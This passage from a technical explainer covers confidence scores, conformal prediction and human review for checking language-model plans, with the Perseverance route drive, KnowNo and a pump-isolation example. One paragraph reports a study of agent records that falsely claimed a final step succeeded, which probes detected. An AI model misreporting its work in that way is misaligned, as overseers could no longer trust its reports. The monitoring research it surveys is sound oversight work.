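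Engineers also reviewed the route and, according to Anthropic, made only minor changes. In one narrow corridor, images taken from the ground showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the rover's drivers used them to split the route more precisely than Claude had. Claude had critiqued and revised its own waypoints, but by Anthropic's account it had not seen those images, so self-critique could not have drawn on them. JPL's account differs slightly, saying that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners.

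JPL does not list what the simulation left out, but the problems rovers have while driving give a good idea. Wheels slip by unpredictable amounts on slopes of mixed ground. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out, although experienced people planned its routes. On Curiosity, another Mars rover, onboard protection software prevented or cut short 116 of the first 738 drives.

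Perseverance also chooses part of its path while driving. Its navigation system photographs the terrain, maps hazards in three dimensions and steers between waypoints, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). NASA JPL's animation of the second drive, *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, shows the alternatives the rover was evaluating from moment to moment. The digital twin could not have checked those choices against the rover's pictures of the ground, because the rover took the pictures after the commands had left Earth.

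Both drives succeeded, but two successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. The drives also can't show how good Claude's routes were on their own, because the drivers had adjusted the plan and the rover was avoiding obstacles itself.

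## Confidence scores for plans and how well they are calibrated

A judge approves or rejects a plan, so a plan that barely passed looks the same as one that passed easily. A confidence score between 0 and 1 can record that difference. Researchers have mostly tested such scores on *runs*, in which a model works through a task one action at a time, and some of the scores can only be calculated once the run is finished. A crew needs the score before starting work on the pump, so these results only partly apply to written plans.

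### Calibration and ranking

A calibrated score matches observed frequency. To measure how far a score falls short, *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts plans into bins with similar scores. In each bin it takes the gap between the average score $\bar{c}_m$ and the share of plans that succeeded $\bar{y}_m$, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of plans $n_m$ in each bin. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each score $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

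$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar{y}_m - \bar{c}_m\right|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. Ranking is measured separately, usually by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good plan scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose ten pump plans go ahead, six succeed, and three scorers had rated them beforehand:

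| Scorer | Scores given | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 to five plans (four succeed), 0.5 to the other five (two succeed) | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.6 to every plan | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 to the six good plans, 0.1 to the four bad ones | 0.52 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

Scorer A is 0.1 too high in both bins, giving 0.9 where 80% of plans succeed and 0.5 where 40% do, so its ECE is 0.1. The four successes at 0.9 each add 0.01 to its Brier total, the failure at 0.9 adds 0.81, and the five plans at 0.5 each add 0.25. The total is 2.1, so the Brier score is 0.21 per plan.

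Scorer B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every plan the same number, so it doesn't help in deciding which plan to worry about. Scorer C's numbers are far off, but an engineer with records of past plans could correct them by replacing 0.2 with 1 and 0.1 with 0. This kind of correction, known as recalibration, can't make scorer B useful because every plan would still get the same number.

Scores like B's occur in practice. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) scored the runs of a small coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on Python tasks. A recalibrated score based on token probabilities had an ECE of 0.002 and an AUROC of 0.52. A score based on the model's internal states had an ECE of 0.040 and an AUROC of 0.78. A buyer who compared only calibration errors would pick the first score, which is barely better than chance at separating successful runs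 from failed ones. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that changing the bins can change which method looks best.

### Where scores come from

The confidence scores that need the least computation use the probabilities a language model already assigns to each token it writes. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole text. That product shrinks as the text gets longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. The method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities. The score also measures how predictable the wording is, so a dangerous step can score high if it is phrased in a predictable way. Different phrasings of the same action, such as "close the inlet valve" and "shut the inlet", split the probability between them, which can lower the score of each.

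A run has many turns, so a confidence score for the whole run depends on how the turns' scores are combined. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested ways of combining them on five models and four sets of tool-use tasks, and found none that worked in every case. When Qwen3.5-9B handled telecom support requests, the average of its turn-by-turn probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73. Using only the first turn's probability gave 0.23, which means that failed runs usually scored higher than successful ones.

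Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. It can state a percentage, which works with any model and needs one extra call. Alternatively, a program can ask the model whether the task succeeded and use the probability it gives to the answer "True". In the same tests, this probability had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on one benchmark, but only 0.23 to 0.66 on airline bookings. As with judging, a model that rates its own plan is likely to miss its own mistakes.

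Agreement among repeated samples can serve as a confidence score without access to the model's internals. The system generates several answers to the same request and measures how similar they are, for example by comparing the sets of actions they contain. Bouchard and Chauhan used three extra runs per task. A run may be impossible to repeat once its actions have changed something in the world, but an unexecuted plan is only text and is easy to resample.

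This method misses mistakes that the model makes every time. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, and a score based on whether its runs reached the same outcome had an AUROC of 0.34 on them, because most comparisons were between two failures. Comparing sets of actions also ignores their order. In the pump example, a good plan drains the pump before opening the casing, while a plan that opens the casing first sprays the crew. Both use the same five actions, so their action sets match perfectly. Taking order into account would distinguish the two plans, but it would also lower the score for harmless differences, such as closing the outlet valve before the inlet.

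Bouchard and Chauhan report average AUROCs across all models and tasks of 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for asking the model and 0.71 for agreement between actions. These averages use the best variant in each case, so a company choosing a variant in advance should expect lower AUROCs.

Internal states are the long lists of numbers that a model computes on the way to each token. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on past runs with known outcomes to predict success from these numbers. This method requires open weights and labelled runs, and each new model needs a new probe. Mammen and colleagues tested it with three small coding models on three kinds of task. In all nine combinations, the best internal-state score had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities.

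Probes are appealing partly because a model's internal states can contain information that its output doesn't show. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that planners may distinguish valid from invalid actions internally even when their output probabilities don't. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested models on records in which the last step was reported as successful, whether or not it was. On a simulated shopping site, the models' own scores had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65, while probes separated the true reports from the false ones perfectly. A probe still can't detect a fault, such as a seized valve, if the model's input contains no evidence of it.

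The fifth source is a separate model trained on features of the run, such as its length or how sharply token probabilities drop between steps. It also needs labelled runs and works best on tasks like those it was trained on.

### Why step scores do not multiply into a plan score

Multiplying the confidence scores of a plan's steps does not reliably give a calibrated score for the whole plan, even when every step score is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show why with a two-step example.

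Suppose one flip of a fair coin decides both steps of a two-step plan. In the first case, both steps succeed on heads and both fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a score of 1/2 for each is calibrated. The product of the scores is 1/4, but the plan succeeds with probability 1/2. In the second case, step one succeeds only on heads and step two only on tails. The step scores are still calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the plan can never succeed.

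Both cases can happen at a plant. If the crew may have gone to the wrong pump, their steps are either all right or all wrong. If the site has only one padlock and the crew tosses a coin to choose which of two valves to lock, each valve has a 50% chance of being locked, but the two are never locked at the same time.

The missing information is the correlation between the steps. If the steps succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes, then

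$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2,$$

where $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of step $i$'s outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. With $p_1 = p_2 = 1/2$, the chance is $1/4 + \rho/4$, which is 1/2 when $\rho = 1$ and 0 when $\rho = -1$. The error is smaller for reliable steps. Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time have a product of 0.81, and the true value must lie between 0.80 and 0.90. With more than two steps, even the correlations between pairs don't settle the answer.

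What can be multiplied is the chance that each step succeeds *given that all the earlier ones did*. If $\lambda$ is the chance that a step fails after a clean start, and it stays constant over $T$ steps, a plan that can't recover from a failed step succeeds with probability

$$R = (1-\lambda)^T.$$

With $\lambda$ at 1%, a five-step plan succeeds 95% of the time and a 50-step plan only 61% of the time.

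Mistakes tend to cluster in the same runs, so multiplying the success rates of individual steps can underestimate the chance of a run without mistakes. Lin and colleagues measured this with Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, a simulated household, counting a step as wrong if it moved the model further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.49, but the actual chance of 20 steps without a mistake was 0.62. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.14 and 0.27.

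That makes the product too pessimistic when the step scores are accurate. Overconfident step scores can instead make it too optimistic. In a companion experiment with chains of four questions, the step scores had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.20, while the chain scores obtained by multiplying them had an ECE of 0.36 to 0.53, mostly because the overconfidence compounded.

### Stated confidence over long runs

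Lin and colleagues also had models state, at every step, the probability that the whole task would succeed. Two models answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles, with a limit of six steps per question. Two others worked in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. For comparison, the researchers fitted a baseline that used only the step number.

| Model and task | ECE, stated | ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number | Early gap | Late gap |
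|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.59 | 0.56 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.248 | – | – | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.53 | 0.76 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.29 | 0.77 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

The gaps are stated confidence minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

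Stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number. On HotpotQA, it ranked runs somewhat better, with a clear advantage for Gemini, but it was worse calibrated, by more than 0.2 for Gemini. In ALFWorld, it was worse at both ranking and calibration. Failing runs there tend to continue until the limit while successful ones finish early, so a high step number suggests failure. Llama's failing runs tended to have higher stated confidence than its successful ones.

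Qwen2.5-32B's pooled ECE of 0.125 hid a large drift across steps. Its confidence was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating on all steps together cut the pooled ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. With Llama, recalibration made the scores nearly constant. Its ECE dropped below 0.001, but its AUROC was 0.50, as with scorer B.

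The models also stated high confidence in their first mistakes. In ALFWorld runs that contained a mistake, Qwen3.5-9B made its first one about a third of the way through, and its stated confidence in that action averaged 0.86. Llama made its first about a fifth of the way through, with an average confidence of 0.84. At most one in ten of these runs succeeded.

Three of the four models are fairly small, and Gemini was tested only on the short task, where its late gap was calculated from just 13 scores. Still, all four models drifted towards overconfidence. The early gaps matter more for a plan written in advance, and early on the two Qwen models were underconfident while the other two were overconfident. A correction worked out for one model could therefore make another's calibration worse.

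### Scores trained on outcomes

Several methods do better by learning from past results. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compute 48 features from the token probabilities of a finished run, including how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, and what it looks like at the start and end. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns the features into a confidence score.

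| Questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, trained score | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: facts | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA: graduate-level science | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HLE: very hard expert questions | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The HLE row has the most impressive calibration but hardly any gain in ranking. The trained score mainly removed the model's overconfidence on these questions and was not much better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

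Calibration also transferred badly to some new tasks. A score trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.304 on GPQA, three times that of a score trained on GPQA itself. One trained on multiple-choice exams had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE. A score trained on seven datasets transferred better. Its ECE was 0.118 on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks not among the seven, against 0.142 for a score trained on GAIA, although the GAIA-trained score still ranked runs better. Plant operators have no reason to expect a score trained on exam questions to be calibrated for pump repairs, and would have to collect their own records.

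Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, score a robot's plan before it moves, which is closer to what the pump crew needs. Their method, CURE, combines three estimates: whether the request is ambiguous ($A$), how likely the plan is to succeed ($p$) and how unfamiliar the task is ($D$). For familiarity, one small network learns to imitate a second, fixed network on known tasks, and the imitation gets worse on tasks unlike them. The uncertainty is then

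$$U = 1 - (1 - 0.6A)\,p + 30D.$$

When a robot sorted objects from a kitchen counter, CURE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with actual success, compared with 0.34 for the best earlier method. When the task was moving blocks and bowls on a table, the figures were 0.64 and 0.33. Much of the kitchen result seems to come from spotting vague requests, since asking a language model whether the request was ambiguous achieved 0.43. CURE also had the advantage of training on labelled tasks, which most of the other methods lacked. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores aren't calibrated to success rates and that each new set of tasks needs fresh training. $U$ can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability.

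### Hard requests and bad plans

A confidence score can have a good AUROC because it separates easy tasks from hard ones, even if it cannot separate good attempts from bad ones at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a scorer bases its scores only on the task, giving 0.9 to every attempt at the first and 0.1 to every attempt at the second. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 attempts but 0.50 within either task, because all ten attempts at a task have the same score.

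The same pattern appears across 80,036 runs by coding agents. A score based only on how often other attempts at the task had failed reached an AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that read the first five turns of each run reached 0.69 overall, but only 0.54 when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same task by the same model. After 20 turns, the same-task AUROC was 0.65. Bouchard and Chauhan, like Mammen and colleagues, scored one run per task, so their AUROCs can't separate the ability to identify hard tasks from the ability to identify which attempts at a task will fail.

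Training doesn't easily make confidence scores reliable. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for stating confidence close to each run's outcome. Its expected calibration error in ALFWorld fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained model could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task.

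Suppose the generator offers two plans for the same pump. A score that reflects only how hard the pump is to isolate will be about the same for both, even if one plan drains the pump too late.

### Using a score alongside a validator

A score is therefore most useful for sorting requests. If plans for isolating a certain type of pump usually get low scores, a supervisor can send those jobs to an experienced engineer first, or have the generator make more attempts at them. A score can also help with questions the site's rules don't settle, such as whether the crew will finish before the shift ends, and it can be used in a rule for when to ask a person. Most of the evidence doesn't support using scores to choose between two valid plans for the same job.

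The confidence score has to be calibrated on the plans that reach the scoring step. Suppose 100 plans score 0.8 and 80 of them are good. If a validator first rejects 15 of the 20 bad plans, 80 of the remaining 85 are good, or 94%, so a score of 0.8 is too low. Engineers need to check the calibration again whenever they change the validator's rules or the generator.

Plans still need checking even when their confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. On average, one in 100 plans with a calibrated score of 0.99 is bad, and the score doesn't show which one. A validator can catch that plan if it breaks an encoded rule. It can also identify the faulty step so that the generator can repair it, which a confidence score for the whole plan can't do.

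Resampling until a plan scores high enough carries the same kind of risk as retrying until a judge approves, because it favours plans whose scores are too high. Bouchard and Chauhan warn against using any of their scores as a safety gate without testing it on the same model and kind of work. The pump company would therefore need to keep records of scored plans and their outcomes.

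## Deciding when to act, check or ask a person

An engineer with records of past scores and outcomes can set cut-offs for when the system acts on a plan, runs another check or asks a person. *Conformal prediction* sets a cut-off from past tasks and works even when the scores are poorly calibrated. The engineer can also compare the cost of a check with the losses it is likely to prevent.

### Conformal prediction with two pumps

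A supervisor types "isolate the cooling pump" at a site that has two cooling pumps. A validator can't tell which one the supervisor means, because a plan for either pump would obey the rules. The language model can list the possible readings and give each a probability, and conformal prediction then decides which readings to keep:

1. Collect past requests with known right answers. These are the calibration tasks.
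2. For each one, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave the right answer. The result is the *nonconformity score*, which is high when the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the site will accept. Call this score $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new request, keep every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$.

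With 19 calibration tasks and an error rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so $\hat{q}$ is the second-highest score. If the two highest scores are 0.68 and 0.83, $\hat{q}$ is 0.68 and the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.32.

| Reading of the request | Probability | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| isolate pump 1 | 0.54 | yes |
| isolate pump 2 | 0.36 | yes |
| isolate both | 0.05 | no |
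| inspect the pumps only | 0.02 | no |
| something not listed | 0.03 | no |

Two readings of the request remain, so the system asks the supervisor which pump to isolate. If the request had named pump 1, the model might have given that reading 0.95, and the system would have gone ahead without asking.

The method works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The system drops the right answer only when that score is one of the two highest, which happens 10% of the time. This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor model gets high nonconformity scores on the calibration tasks, which lowers the cut-off, so the system keeps more options and asks more questions.

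Lower target error rates require more calibration tasks. With 19 tasks and a target of 1%, step 3 requires a 20th score, which doesn't exist, so the system has to keep every option. A 1% target requires at least 99 calibration tasks, and a 0.1% target requires at least 999.

### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to language-model planning in a system called KnowNo. The model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds "an option not listed here" as E. Each option's score is the probability the model gives its letter, so a longer description doesn't lower an action's score. If only one option passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out. If several pass, a person chooses among them, or stops the robot if none is right.

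The researchers tested KnowNo on real robots. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. A mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, followed ambiguous or risky requests, such as putting "the bowl" in the microwave when one of the two bowls was metal. KnowNo was compared with a simpler rule that added options in order of probability until their combined probability reached a set level.

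| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food | simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Toy food | never asks | 41% | 38% | – |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | never asks | 62% | 51% | – |

KnowNo met both targets for choosing the right plan. It completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and not whether the robot carries it out successfully. It also asked for help at least once in 92% of the toy-food trials, even though each involved only three items.

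When GPT-3.5 replaced the original model, it favoured options D and E whatever they contained. In a test without the robot, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks.

### Tasks with several steps

A cut-off calibrated for single steps is too weak for a whole plan. If it excludes the right action 10% of the time at each of five steps, it could do so at least once in up to half of all tasks. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks and score each task by its worst step. If the right actions in a past task had probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.35, the task's nonconformity score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

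The robot then uses this cut-off at every step. The right action passes at every step exactly when its lowest probability across the steps passes, so the 90% now applies to the whole task. But a longer task is more likely to include a step where the right action has a low probability, so the cut-off tends to fall as tasks get longer, and the robot asks more often.

Training can reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small model, Gemma3-1B, to move objects around a simulated grid. Their method adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

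$$L = L_{\text{usual}} + \lambda\,\psi\,\max(0,\ p_{\text{rival}} - \delta).$$

Here $\delta$ is the current conformal cut-off and $p_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest probability given to a wrong action. The factor $\psi$ is close to 1 when the right action passes the cut-off and close to 0 when it doesn't. Training therefore pushes that wrong action out of the set only once the right action is in it.

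| Target | Training | Steps with a question | Tasks correct, with help | Tasks without any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 95% | ordinary | 12.7% | 98.7% | 41.2% |
| 95% | CoFineLLM | 9.7% | 98.7% | 49.8% |
| 85% | CoFineLLM | 1.0% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| 96% | CoFineLLM | 13.3% | 99.0% | 38.3% |

Most of the reduction came from ordinary training, which cut questions from one at every step to one in about eight steps. In the last two rows, raising the success target from 85% to 96% improved actual success by only two percentage points but cut the share of tasks finished without a question from 92% to 38%.

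### Choosing among whole plans

Conformal methods can also set how many complete attempts a system keeps. In *Conf-Gen*, Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 carry out tasks on real websites, such as finding a hotel, and estimate how much of each task it had completed. The system kept generating attempts until an estimate passed a calibrated cut-off. A single attempt succeeded about 60% of the time. With fewer than two attempts on average, the system could guarantee at least one success in over 65% of tasks, and this rose to nearly 80% with more attempts.

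That guarantee applies to the whole set of attempts, so someone still has to pick the good one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest running the attempts in a simulation and letting the user choose which plan to execute. In the pump example, a validator could first remove the plans that break a rule.

They also used the method to decide when a chatbot had asked enough clarifying questions. GPT-4o scored how clear each request was, and the chatbot answered once the score passed the cut-off. The chatbot asked more questions as the target rose, but did not always ask the maximum number.

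### What the guarantee covers

In symbols, conformal prediction guarantees that

$$P(\text{the kept set contains the right option}) \geq 1-\varepsilon.$$

This probability is an average over both new tasks like those used for calibration and the random choice of calibration tasks, so a site that calibrates once may have a true rate below its target. With 19 tasks and a 90% target, there is about a one in 12 chance that the true rate is below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks and a slightly stricter cut-off to be 99% confident of meeting their target.

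The guarantee applies to the average over all requests, not to each one. Suppose nine in ten requests are routine, and the system keeps the right option for 97% of those but for only 27% of the unusual ones. The average is 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the system drops the right option for most unusual requests.

It also does not limit errors to 10% of the actions the system takes without asking. KnowNo acted without asking on about a third of the kitchen tasks, so an overall error allowance of 15% would permit up to 45% of those actions to be wrong if all the errors occurred among them.

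Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, limit how often a system may act on a wrong answer. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system finds past debates in a similar state and makes a cautious estimate of how often the leading answer was right. If the estimate never gets high enough, the system hands the question to a person. It answered up to 84% of a benchmark's questions by itself, and up to 96% of those answers were correct.

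When the system acted, it used only 9–12% of its error budget. The researchers had used training data to choose budgets that would keep this figure at 10% or below, so a low figure alone doesn't show that the system is very safe. The guarantee also assumes that debates in similar states have similar chances of being right, which the researchers could test but not prove.

### What breaks it

A bound calibrated on one kind of work can be wrong for another. *Green SARC* (2026), on controlling the costs of AI agents, calibrated a bound on short conversations and applied it to long ones. The bound held 98.8% of the time against a target of 90%, so the system rejected work needlessly. In another setting, the bound could hold less often than intended. Continually updating the cut-off brought the rate back to 90.0%, but a site can do that only if it keeps learning the right answers. *Domain-Shift-Aware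 Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) instead gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompt. A change of setting doesn't always hurt performance. When Wang and colleagues moved their trained model to a different grid with new objects, it still got 98.1% of 80 tasks right with help.

Even changing the settings on the same model can make the kept set less likely to contain the right answer. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models under 12 combinations of temperature and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. When they calibrated and tested with the same settings, the kept set contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When only the calibration settings differed, the average fell to 63.9% and the worst case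 to 50.8%. These figures cover one benchmark and one deployed setting. With other combinations, the rate fell less or the kept sets became too cautious.

In the pump example, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each option's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Pump 1 rises from 0.54 to 0.69, while pump 2 falls from 0.36 to 0.30, just below the cut-off of 0.32. The system now isolates pump 1 without asking, although the request is as ambiguous as before. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for each setting that might be in use and applying the most cautious cut-off. When a new model version requires recalibration, Samani and Atkeson recommend recording everything that changed, since model or equipment updates often come with other changes.

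The right option may also be missing from the list. KnowNo's option E covers this case, but it helps only if the model gives it enough probability. If the model often overlooks the right action and is confident in the wrong ones, calibration lowers the cut-off so that E passes it more often, and the robot asks many more questions. This correction depends on someone labelling the calibration tasks correctly. For example, an expert who doesn't know about a bypass valve will mark a plan as right even though it ignores the valve.

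A language model that supplies the labels can introduce errors. In the website experiment, GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks, scored its own progress and judged whether it had succeeded, so the guarantee applies only to what GPT-4.1 labels as success. If one in ten of its success labels is wrong and it never labels a real success as a failure, a guarantee of 80% falls to 72% for actual success.

Random labelling mistakes are less dangerous than systematic ones. When *IntroConformal* (2026) flipped up to 15% of the labels on claims about images, the cut-off became stricter and the measured risk fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%. In *SCOPE* (2026), which calibrates language-model judges, flipping 20% of the labels made many configurations refuse almost every case. But a judge that shares its generator's blind spots makes mistakes in one direction, which *IntroConformal* warns could loosen the cut-off.

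### When a check is worth its cost

A conformal cut-off limits how often the right option drops out, but it takes no account of what a mistake would cost. Samani and Atkeson recommend checking a plan when acting on it directly has a higher expected cost than checking it first, counting the check's own errors. Let $q$ be the chance that the plan is bad, $L$ the loss if a crew follows a bad plan, $c$ the cost of the check and $D$ the cost of dealing with a rejection. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again as the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, the expected costs are

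$$\text{act: } qL \qquad\qquad \text{check: } c + q\alpha L + \big[q(1-\alpha) + (1-q)\beta\big]D.$$

Take an engineer's review that costs £50, misses 20% of bad plans and rejects 5% of good ones, with each rejection costing £500 in delay. If 1% of plans are bad:

| Loss from a bad plan | Act directly | Check first | Checking pays if the share of bad plans exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | £2,000 | £479 | about 1 in 2,100 |
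| £1,000 | £10 | £81 | about 18% |

For the dangerous job, even a check that misses a fifth of bad plans is worth having unless the generator is extremely reliable. The comparison doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, since in every 1,000 plans the check would still approve two bad ones. A site would normally set a limit on the risk to people first, then use costs to choose among the options that meet it.

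*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that have a score for every answer, which takes few resources, and a check that takes more but is always right. It proves that if the score is calibrated, the best rule has two cut-offs. The system accepts answers above the upper one, rejects answers below the lower one and runs the check on those in between. At each score, it takes the option with the lowest expected loss.

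Suppose a perfect check costs £50, releasing a bad plan loses £200,000 and rejecting a good one loses £500. The system should then reject plans with a confidence score below 0.1, accept those above 0.99975 and check the rest. Few confidence scores are reliable that close to 1, so in practice the system would check every plan it didn't reject. In high-stakes work, a cheap score therefore saves money mainly by letting the system discard obviously bad plans before checking them.

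The savings are larger when mistakes are less serious. Kiyani and colleagues tested the rule on small Sudoku puzzles, where a language model proposed one digit at a time. The error targets below apply both to accepting wrong digits and to rejecting right ones without a resource-intensive check.

| Rule | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| check every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
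| error targets of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| error targets of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| never check | 33.6% | 0 |

### Why some checks should be random

A system that stops checking plans can no longer detect whether its generator has got worse. Samani and Atkeson give the example of a system that stops checking GPT-4's plans once they have proved mostly valid. If an update then makes the plans worse, the recorded success rate stays the same because no new results are added.

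The remedy, which Kiyani and colleagues build into their method, is to check some plans at random, including those the system would normally accept. The upper cut-off rises whenever a thorough check finds a bad answer that the system would have accepted, and drops slightly when the check finds a bad answer that the system would not have accepted. Answers checked only by chance get more weight, in proportion to how unlikely the check was.

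The same weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate. Suppose the pump company checks all 1,000 doubtful plans in a year and finds 50 bad ones. It also checks a random 200 (5%) of the other 4,000 and finds two bad ones. Each of those two counts as 20, so the estimate is 90 bad plans in 5,000, or 1.8%. Pooling the checked plans without weighting would give 52 in 1,200, or 4.3%.

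The guarantee from Kiyani and colleagues requires no assumption about the stream of questions, so it holds when the work changes, unlike that of a fixed conformal cut-off. But it can be very loose. With a 10% random-check rate and 1,000 bad answers, their formula allows the false-acceptance rate to exceed its target by about 30 percentage points or more at 95% confidence. In their experiments, error rates settled near the 15% target, which is far too high for opening pumps.

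Random audits are also slow to catch a problem. If the company audits 5% of its unchecked plans, an average of 19 bad plans will reach crews before an audit catches one, even if every audit is perfect. That may be tolerable for clerical work, but for isolation plans, random audits make more sense as a test of a judge or reviewer whose approvals still have to pass a validator.

### The person as a fallible checker

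KnowNo's guarantee holds only if the person always answers correctly. If the robot asks in 67% of tasks and the person chooses wrongly in 5% of those, the guaranteed success rate drops from 85% to about 82%. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend estimating how well both the person and the model make decisions before deciding which of them should choose.

There is little measured evidence on how often people approve wrong machine-written plans. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault, so they missed defects that caused no visible error, yet they were confident. A supervisor who reads an isolation plan and finds it sensible could miss the bypass in the same way. The finding matters more because 74% of the 86 deployed systems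 in a survey the same paper cites relied mainly on human evaluation.

Reviewers also need to see enough detail to catch errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a specific command. A supervisor might approve "close the inlet" while the command sent to the control system names a valve on another pump. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch such errors, and that people need to supervise the work as it happens.

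Workload and time pressure probably make reviewers worse, but there is even less evidence for this. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users click approve by reflex, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or rushed requests can lower the quality of review. Neither gives an error rate that a site could use. The amount of review needed is also hard to predict from a model's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

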